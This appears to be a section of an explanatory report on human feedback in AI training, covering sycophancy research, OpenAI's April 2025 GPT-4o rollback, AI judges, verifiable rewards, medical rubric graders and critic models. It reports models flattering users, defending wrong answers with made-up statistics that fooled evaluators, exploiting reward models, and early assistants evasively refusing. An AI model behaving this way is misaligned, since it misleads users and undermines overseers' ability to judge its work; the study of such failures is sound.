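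Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback on users' texts and the repetition of their mistakes both increased. Shapira and colleagues later explained how the same reward model can both increase and reduce sycophancy. For each of many factual questions that came with a user's wrong suggestion, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Drawing more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version trained only by imitation.

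*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's judgments matched people's on about 92% of test items. The study applied this method to three collections of human choices: Anthropic's comparisons, votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and Community Alignment, which comes from raters in five countries. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures.

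| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share won by the more agreeable answer, where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate, as with valid factual claims. They conclude that raters do not generally teach models to flatter. This weakens the simplest account of sycophancy, but a 59% share is slightly larger than the 56% in the antibiotics example, and training can enlarge the preference. They also acknowledge that a model could learn a broad link between agreement and reward from data in which most of the agreement was deserved, but they did not test this by training a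 model on these comparisons.

When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, preferred answers leaned towards agreement by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but slightly away from it, by 2.3 points, in Community Alignment. The people, prompts and instructions all differed, so it is uncertain what caused the gap between the datasets.

Newer models are still sycophantic, though to very different degrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, a model changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. The second figure is a better measure of harm, because the first also includes cases where a model corrected a wrong answer.

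Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight recent models on counterintuitive probability problems, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 59% when the prompt contained no suggestion. It fell by an average of 11% when the user suggested a wrong number, and by 7% when the user also gave faulty reasoning for it. When the prompt instead included a wrong argument that another model had produced, accuracy fell by 34%, which would take 59% down to about 39%. Every configuration lost accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. The study used only 20 problems, and a model that follows a plausible argument may be reasoning badly rather than deferring to the user.

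Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers can evidently bring sycophancy close to zero on such a test, but the study does not show which training methods achieved this. The average rate was 34.2% with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% with those who seemed open to it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

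The best-documented failure in a product was an update of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and changes to memory. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

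A small change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering one 1 point ahead. If the user ratings carry 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.2 points. At 40%, it trails by 0.1 points.

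When an answer flatters a user, that same user gives the thumbs-up, soon after reading it. Shapira and colleagues would expect the tilt towards flattering answers to be strongest in this situation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes a 2025 experiment on personal conflicts in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. People who react this way will not give sycophantic answers lower ratings.

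OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Staff who tried the model by hand did not identify sycophancy, but some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval, so a model that had become better at pleasing people would do well in both.

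By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

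OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception or a poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and let users choose among several default personalities.

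This account comes from OpenAI, which did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, or explain what the primary signal consisted of. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, welcomed the explanation but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* collects his comments and those of other former staff. The episode shows a danger of thumbs feedback that, if OpenAI is right, other reward signals had been holding in check.

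### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF can make people worse at judging answers, using two tasks with known solutions. In QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program, and an average of 34 tests check whether it works. The models had 7 billion parameters and were first trained to imitate people's answers or correct programs.

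For QuALITY, the researchers trained one version against a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

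The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. Readers had three minutes per question, while programmers had ten and could run the code. The evaluators did not know which answers came from the model trained with RLHF. The false approval rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

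| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False approval rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. After the language model was trained with the specific reward model, readers did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

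Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the result. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every case, so a few gullible people did not produce it either. The researchers also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward and not in reinforcement learning itself.

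The trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, but passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily tell it was wrong.

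At 250 words a minute, a person can read about a fifth of a QuALITY passage in three minutes, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument. The results therefore apply most directly to raters who cannot check the answer in the time available. The programming result is also less direct evidence about RLHF, because an automatic test replaced the reward model. Larger models, or evaluators with more time or skill, might give different results.

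Shapira and colleagues later measured a rise in sycophancy after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding, though it concerns agreement with a user rather than evaluators' ability to spot mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, also in later work, challenge the broader idea that raters reward agreement whether or not it is deserved. Their challenge does not contradict Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators wanted the right answer but could not find it.

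### How far the remedies go

Developers can tell raters to reward corrections. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that how raters treat a false claim can depend on who they are and what instructions they receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how many comparisons involve invalid claims and adjusting the mix before training. But instructions cannot give raters knowledge they lack. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and most verdicts on the model trained with the specific reward were still wrong.

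Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Answers selected with this version were somewhat less sycophantic than those selected with the ordinary one. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary version picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time when choosing from 4,096 attempts, while a judge that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time.

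Another option is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the antibiotics example, deducting 0.24 points from every answer that endorses the belief returns the model to its original 30%. The method preserves any sycophancy the model started with, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. The researchers did not train a model with the deduction, but they cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

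Tools for checking answers help when they catch errors the rater would otherwise miss. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study had no internet access, so they probably made more errors on hard misconceptions than raters who can look things up would. But the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run every program and still approved nearly half of the incorrect ones, because the trained models' programs passed the few simple tests that people wrote. The next section covers AI critics, which point out errors to raters and might extend such checks.

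Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or imitation must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues reply that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained. Replacing raters with AI judges does not automatically solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge with written criteria for values such as supportiveness. They deliberately chose 20 values likely to favour agreement. On average, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised a value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite.

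Sycophancy can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The study used invented users and test questions, so the figures do not measure how often the problem occurs in real conversations. However, chatbots that remember their users give the model the same kind of information.

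## AI judges, written rules and checkable answers as substitutes for raters

The argument that human feedback is a core ingredient depends on nothing else being able to replace people's judgements of model answers. Since 2022 developers have tried to replace those judgements by having a second model compare the answers, a program check them against a known result, or a model grade them against criteria that specialists wrote. They have also built models that point out errors to raters, which changes the rater's job without replacing the rater.

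### Written principles in place of raters

Anthropic's early assistants often avoided sensitive subjects. They gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that", and sometimes kept doing so for the rest of the conversation, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to remove this habit without using any human labels of harm. (Yuntao Bai was also the first author of the earlier Anthropic paper on crowdworkers' comparisons.)

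The researchers started with a model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness, which would assist with almost anything. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the same model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and prompted it again to rewrite the answer. In the rewritten version, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. Each harmful prompt went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting, each based on one of 16 short principles picked at random. Anthropic then trained a base model to imitate the rewritten answers along with ordinary helpful ones.

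In the reinforcement learning stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model received both answers and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The reward model was then trained on the probabilities the separate model gave to each answer, instead of on a rater's choice.

Training on an AI judge's probabilities pushes the scores of two answers apart less than training on a rater's clicks. If the judge gives one answer 80%, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With a click, a wider gap always lowers the loss. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40%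 and 60%, which caps the best-fitting gap at about 0.4, compared with 4.6 for a 99% verdict.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human comparisons, and only slightly less helpful. The new models were also almost never evasive. But Anthropic had changed its instructions since collecting the human comparisons. The crowdworkers who tested the models were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasive one, while the earlier crowdworkers were not. The experiment shows that a short list of principles can change how a model refuses, but not that an AI judge is better than people who follow the same instructions.

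Too much training on AI feedback also caused over-optimisation. Some models became too harsh or told users in stock phrases that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

People still wrote the principles, the example critiques and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts. They also made all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, so Anthropic had replaced raters for only one of the two qualities it was training. The researchers described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and thought a wider group should revise them. But a list of principles has a clear advantage over tens of thousands of ratings, because anyone can read it and object to it.

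### AI labels compared with human labels

A fairer comparison keeps the task and the training method fixed and changes only who chooses between the outputs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They used the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected and Anthropic's early dialogues, both of which came with human choices. They trained one set of models on those choices and another on choices made by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model.

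AI judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed each pair twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If the judge gives an answer 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 60%. The trained models were the smallest in the PaLM 2 family. People then judged their answers:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
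| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. On a third task, evaluators considered 88% of the answers harmless after AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% for the starting model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

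For summaries and everyday dialogue, an AI judge can replace the raters without people noticing a difference. The researchers still used human choices to pick the judge's prompts, based on how often its labels matched those choices on a few thousand examples. The results measure which answers evaluators liked, not whether the answers were correct. Training on either human or AI feedback made answers longer, but the advantage over the starting model remained after a correction for length. On a fourth collection, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, neither kind of feedback produced a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

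In another experiment, a model was trained on its own judgments. The starting version graded the dialogue answers from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. People preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. Apart from the researchers' grading instructions, the training added no new information about people's tastes, so the model must already have been able to tell better answers from worse ones. Training made it produce the better ones more often, which is good evidence that feedback mainly draws out existing abilities.

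### Answers a program can check

Some answers are right or wrong regardless of what raters think. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested how far a model can improve on checkable answers alone. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only automatic rewards and skipping the usual training on demonstrations. For mathematics problems, a program gave a 1 if the final answer matched the known one and a 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, it ran the code against tests. A further reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning and the result in their proper places.

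For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training signal for each answer depended on how the whole group did:

signal = (reward for this answer − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Ignoring the formatting reward, if four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a signal of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right ones more likely. If only one is right, its signal is nearly 4. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are all the same, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

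On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also wrote much longer answers and increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during the training.

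R1-Zero is the strongest evidence against the claim that a model needs raters to reason better, but humans still influenced it. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had learned from a large amount of mathematics and code on the web, which let it produce plausible solutions for the training to select from. The web pages also included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of what raters taught those models may have reached R1-Zero.

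People also wrote most of the problems. The mathematics set alone contained 26,000 exam and competition questions, each with a known answer. For competitive programming, DeepSeek later had a model write candidate tests for 7,655 problems. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to discard faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that exposed errors. Test quality matters because Wen and colleagues had found that a reward based on the two easiest tests produced wrong programs that people struggled to catch.

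A correct answer can also come from unsound reasoning. DeepSeek's program checked only the result, so a flawed argument that reliably led to the right number earned full reward. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. Many requests can be checked only in part. Lambert's example is a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good.

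### Rubrics and the HealthBench example

Medical advice usually has no answer key, but a doctor can list what a good reply should contain. Lambert describes how such lists, called rubrics, extend reinforcement learning to subjects without answer keys, with a language model as the grader. The best-documented large collection of rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench, which is a test rather than a training method but shows how well a model can apply criteria that specialists wrote.

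According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion describes content that the answer should include or avoid. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the conversation and decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

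The usual measure of agreement between this grader and physicians is the macro-F1 score. Suppose a physician decides that an answer meets 70 of 100 criteria, and the grader agrees on 60 of those 70 and on 20 of the other 30. For the criteria that the answer met, the F1 score is

2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 10 + 10) = 0.86

where the two tens are the criteria that the grader wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected. The same calculation for the unmet criteria gives 0.67, and the macro-F1 is the average, 0.76. A grader that accepted everything would agree with the physician 70% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The measure therefore penalises a grader that is too generous.

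The HealthBench grader scored 0.709 against physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 answers and got 0.707. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. The grader is therefore about as good as one physician at predicting another's verdict.

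That is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed in about 22.5% of cases. Differences in rubric design explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and the physicians' specialties did not explain it either. Most of the variation came from the individual cases. Better rubric wording would therefore probably not make physicians, or a grader that imitates them, much more consistent.

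The grader matches physicians much more closely when they settle their disagreements first. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians graded 197 items and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 matched the final grade on 189 items (96%). The first two physicians already agreed closely, so these items were probably clearer than HealthBench as a whole. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between physicians and a similar grader of answers to surgical patients' questions.

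Model judges that do well on one task may not do well on another. The researchers who found the 96% agreement also tested model judges on detecting invented medical claims. They measured agreement with physicians using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A GPT-based judge scored 0.638 and a Claude-based judge scored 0.369.

Specialists therefore have a new job, auditing the automatic grader. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics each judged the same 159 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and called in a fourth when those two disagreed. The grader could pass by scoring at least as well as the physicians' lower quartile, which for three physicians lies between the lowest and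 middle scores. At least three physicians reviewed every example in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's later test based on real chats with clinicians, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

Physicians also wrote their own answers. In tests of September 2024 models, physicians working without a model's help scored lowest, and by April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors evidently find it easier to list what a good answer should contain than to write one that includes it all. But a checklist rewards coverage, and a doctor typing a reply probably mentions fewer points, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse advice.

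Average scores also hide failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was about a third lower, and models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Training a model on the average could raise its score without fixing these failures.

The agreement figures also come from answers that no model had been trained to write for this grader. Training would reward a model for exploiting the grader's mistakes, so a 4% error rate in testing is weak evidence of the rate after the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models.

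### Critics that help raters

AI can also help raters catch errors they would otherwise miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to find mistakes, mainly in code. CriticGPT quotes part of an answer and comments on what is wrong with it. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside one folder, but it only checked whether a file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name began the same way would also pass the check.

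Training a critic model requires someone to recognise good criticism, which is hard if nobody knows where the mistakes are. OpenAI's contractors therefore added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, described each one, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily see which ones had found the bug because they knew where it was. Critics trained without these planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often about which critique was better.

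The human work was valuable. The researchers estimated that a critic without the special training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to find as many planted bugs, though they called this a naive extrapolation. But the trained critic outperformed the kind of people who had trained it. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

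Models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. The edited critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented problems.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they lowered its rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted a convincing but false criticism. Still, a gap this large suggests that raters miss many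 real errors.

OpenAI did not test whether training on critic-assisted ratings would produce a better model, because the experiment was too expensive. McAleese and colleagues warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which training might then amplify. In later systems, an AI judge may both criticize the answers and choose between them, with no human rater to reject a mistake it invents. DeepSeek, for example, instructed its judge to write its own answer first, then find and correct the mistakes in the two answers it was comparing.

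### What each signal changed

Developers don't disclose what share of the comparisons used to train their newest models came from humans and what share came from AI. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with its collection methods. The best evidence on what each training signal does therefore comes from developers who published scores after every stage of training.

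DeepSeek did this for R1, the model it built after R1-Zero. R1-Zero was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers started again from the same base model and trained it in four stages:

1. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a model rewrote thousands more examples in the same way, and people checked them. The base model learned to imitate the results.
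2. Reinforcement learning followed, with checkable rewards and a bonus for staying in one language.
3. The model imitated about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 were correct reasoning answers sampled after the second stage.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table covers two tests with definite answers (AIME and GPQA, a set of hard science questions), one test of how well a model follows precise instructions (IF-Eval), and two in which a language model judges open-ended answers (AlpacaEval and ArenaHard).

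| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Checkable rewards mainly improved reasoning. In the second stage, the AIME score rose by 15 points, while IF-Eval barely changed and ArenaHard fell. In the final stage, AIME rose by less than 2 points and AlpacaEval by more than 25. That stage used both kinds of reward, so their effects can't be completely separated from the table, but the preference scores were its main addition.

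Training on examples improved both the model's reasoning and its ability to follow instructions. After the first stage, it scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% for R1-Zero at the start of its training. A few thousand samples of R1-Zero's reasoning, which people had edited and checked, were enough to pass on much of what R1-Zero had learned. These samples also produced most of the improvement in following instructions.

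The gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard came from AI feedback, not human raters. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared 66,000 pairs of answers to train the helpfulness reward model. It judged each pair four times, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also used ArenaHard's own judging format, so some of the improvement on ArenaHard may come from training for that format. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the model began to exploit the reward models when training ran longer.

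Making the reasoning pleasant to read had drawbacks. The bonus for staying in one language slightly reduced performance, and R1 never matched R1-Zero on GPQA. Training on the edited examples also made R1 more likely to write "I" in its reasoning. Guo and colleagues warned that users may trust such text more than they should, because the style came from DeepSeek's engineering choices and was not a sign of human-like thought.

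Other developers' results fit this division. RLHF left GPT-4's exam scores almost unchanged, and Rufus-Air's final preference stage mainly improved its open-ended answers and creative writing. Refusals followed written rules most closely, as Anthropic's principles showed. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. But the gains in reasoning are established only for problems with definite answers. Kraishan found that reasoning models were no less biased than ordinary ones on management decisions without a single right answer.

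### What is left of the ingredient claim

Nelson predicted in his Scientific American essay that models would always need human workers to keep improving. R1-Zero improved by 62 percentage points on AIME without anyone judging its answers. Google's model improved at dialogue by grading itself. If the "core ingredient" is people's judgements of model answers, these experiments contradict the claim that a model cannot improve without it.

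Singh defends a broader version, arguing that all the main ways of aligning a model depend critically on human input. She includes hand-written safety filters and databases of trusted documents, because somebody has to write the rules or vet the documents. The methods in this section also depend on people, who wrote Anthropic's principles, HealthBench's criteria and the problems that R1-Zero solved. Physicians decided whether HealthBench's grader was good enough. But people also write the rules for a tax calculator and check its results. If the claim covers every human decision behind a system, it is true of all software, and we learn little about artificial intelligence from it.

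People still have to decide what counts as a good answer for an automatic reward and check from time to time that the reward still measures it. Neither job requires a large workforce. AI judges could help with the checking, but Singh notes that researchers still have to establish whether models can stand in for human preferences, which they can only do by comparing the models' judgments with people's.

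Using fewer human judgements gives each one more influence. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 each, so one careless contractor affected a small share of the data. Anthropic used 16 principles for 182,831 comparisons, or about 11,400 per principle. A badly worded principle would bias all of its comparisons in the same direction, and generating more comparisons would not average out the error.

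## The human-in-the-loop pattern and what rater evidence implies for it

Strictly, a human-in-the-loop system is one that cannot proceed without a person's input or approval, but companies also use the phrase loosely for any arrangement in which people label, check, watch or rate. These arrangements differ in who acts, when they act and what their action changes:

| Place | Who acts | When | What the action changes |
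|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling for training | Raters | Before release | The model's parameters, and so every later answer |
| Setting the standard for evaluation | Specialists | Before release and at intervals afterwards | The score that decides whether the system is good enough |
| Approving single outputs | A user or employee | Before each output takes effect | That output |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | An operator | While the system runs | Whatever the operator stops or corrects in time |
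| Rating after release | Users | After reading an answer | Nothing at once, and perhaps a later version |

Suppose a chatbot tells people which government benefits they can claim. A rater who rewarded clear answers during training has slightly affected everything it writes, while a clerk who reads each reply before it goes out affects one claimant at a time. A supervisor who watches the logs can switch the chatbot off if it gives bad advice, but only after some claimants have read it. Monitoring and users' ratings fall outside the strict definition of human-in-the-loop, because the chatbot keeps answering even if nobody steps in or rates it.

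Setting the standard is easy to overlook because it does not involve working on individual answers. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam imagines a chatbot of this kind that correctly explains who qualifies for a scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because the citizen would miss the deadline. Someone in authority has to decide what the chatbot should help people do before the reviewers' verdicts can be counted.

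### From training to approval

People often argue that if human judgement in training made a model useful, a person should also approve what it produces. That conclusion follows only if the reviewer catches the model's errors, judges independently of the model, and has the time, knowledge and authority to overrule it.

Success in training does not establish any of them. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of choices, so one careless click hardly matters as long as raters' mistakes are mostly random. When a person approves a single answer, no other choices offset a careless click, so it can release a mistake. Raters also usually pick the better of two answers, while an approver has to decide whether a single answer is good enough, and people judge less consistently when they have nothing to compare an answer with.

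Raters can also train a model that outperforms people like them, as OpenAI's contractors did with CriticGPT. This does not mean that the same contractors could reliably check CriticGPT's output.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply closely to approval.

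They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored higher than about 74% of people without it. But on average, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

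The average hides a large difference between two kinds of case. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. The researchers illustrate this with one study that used the same interface and the same kind of participants for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
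|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, participants alone were wrong 45% of the time and the AI 27%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews, so participants who always knew when to trust the AI could have reached about 88% accuracy. Participants working with the AI reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both rows of the table.

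Comparing a combination with the higher of two measured scores makes the test a little harder, because chance sometimes raises the higher score. But the combination faced the same disadvantage where people were stronger, and still won. The losses were also concentrated in decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when deciding whether to approve an output, even an essay. In creation tasks, such as writing or drawing, the combination had a slight advantage (g of 0.19) that was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

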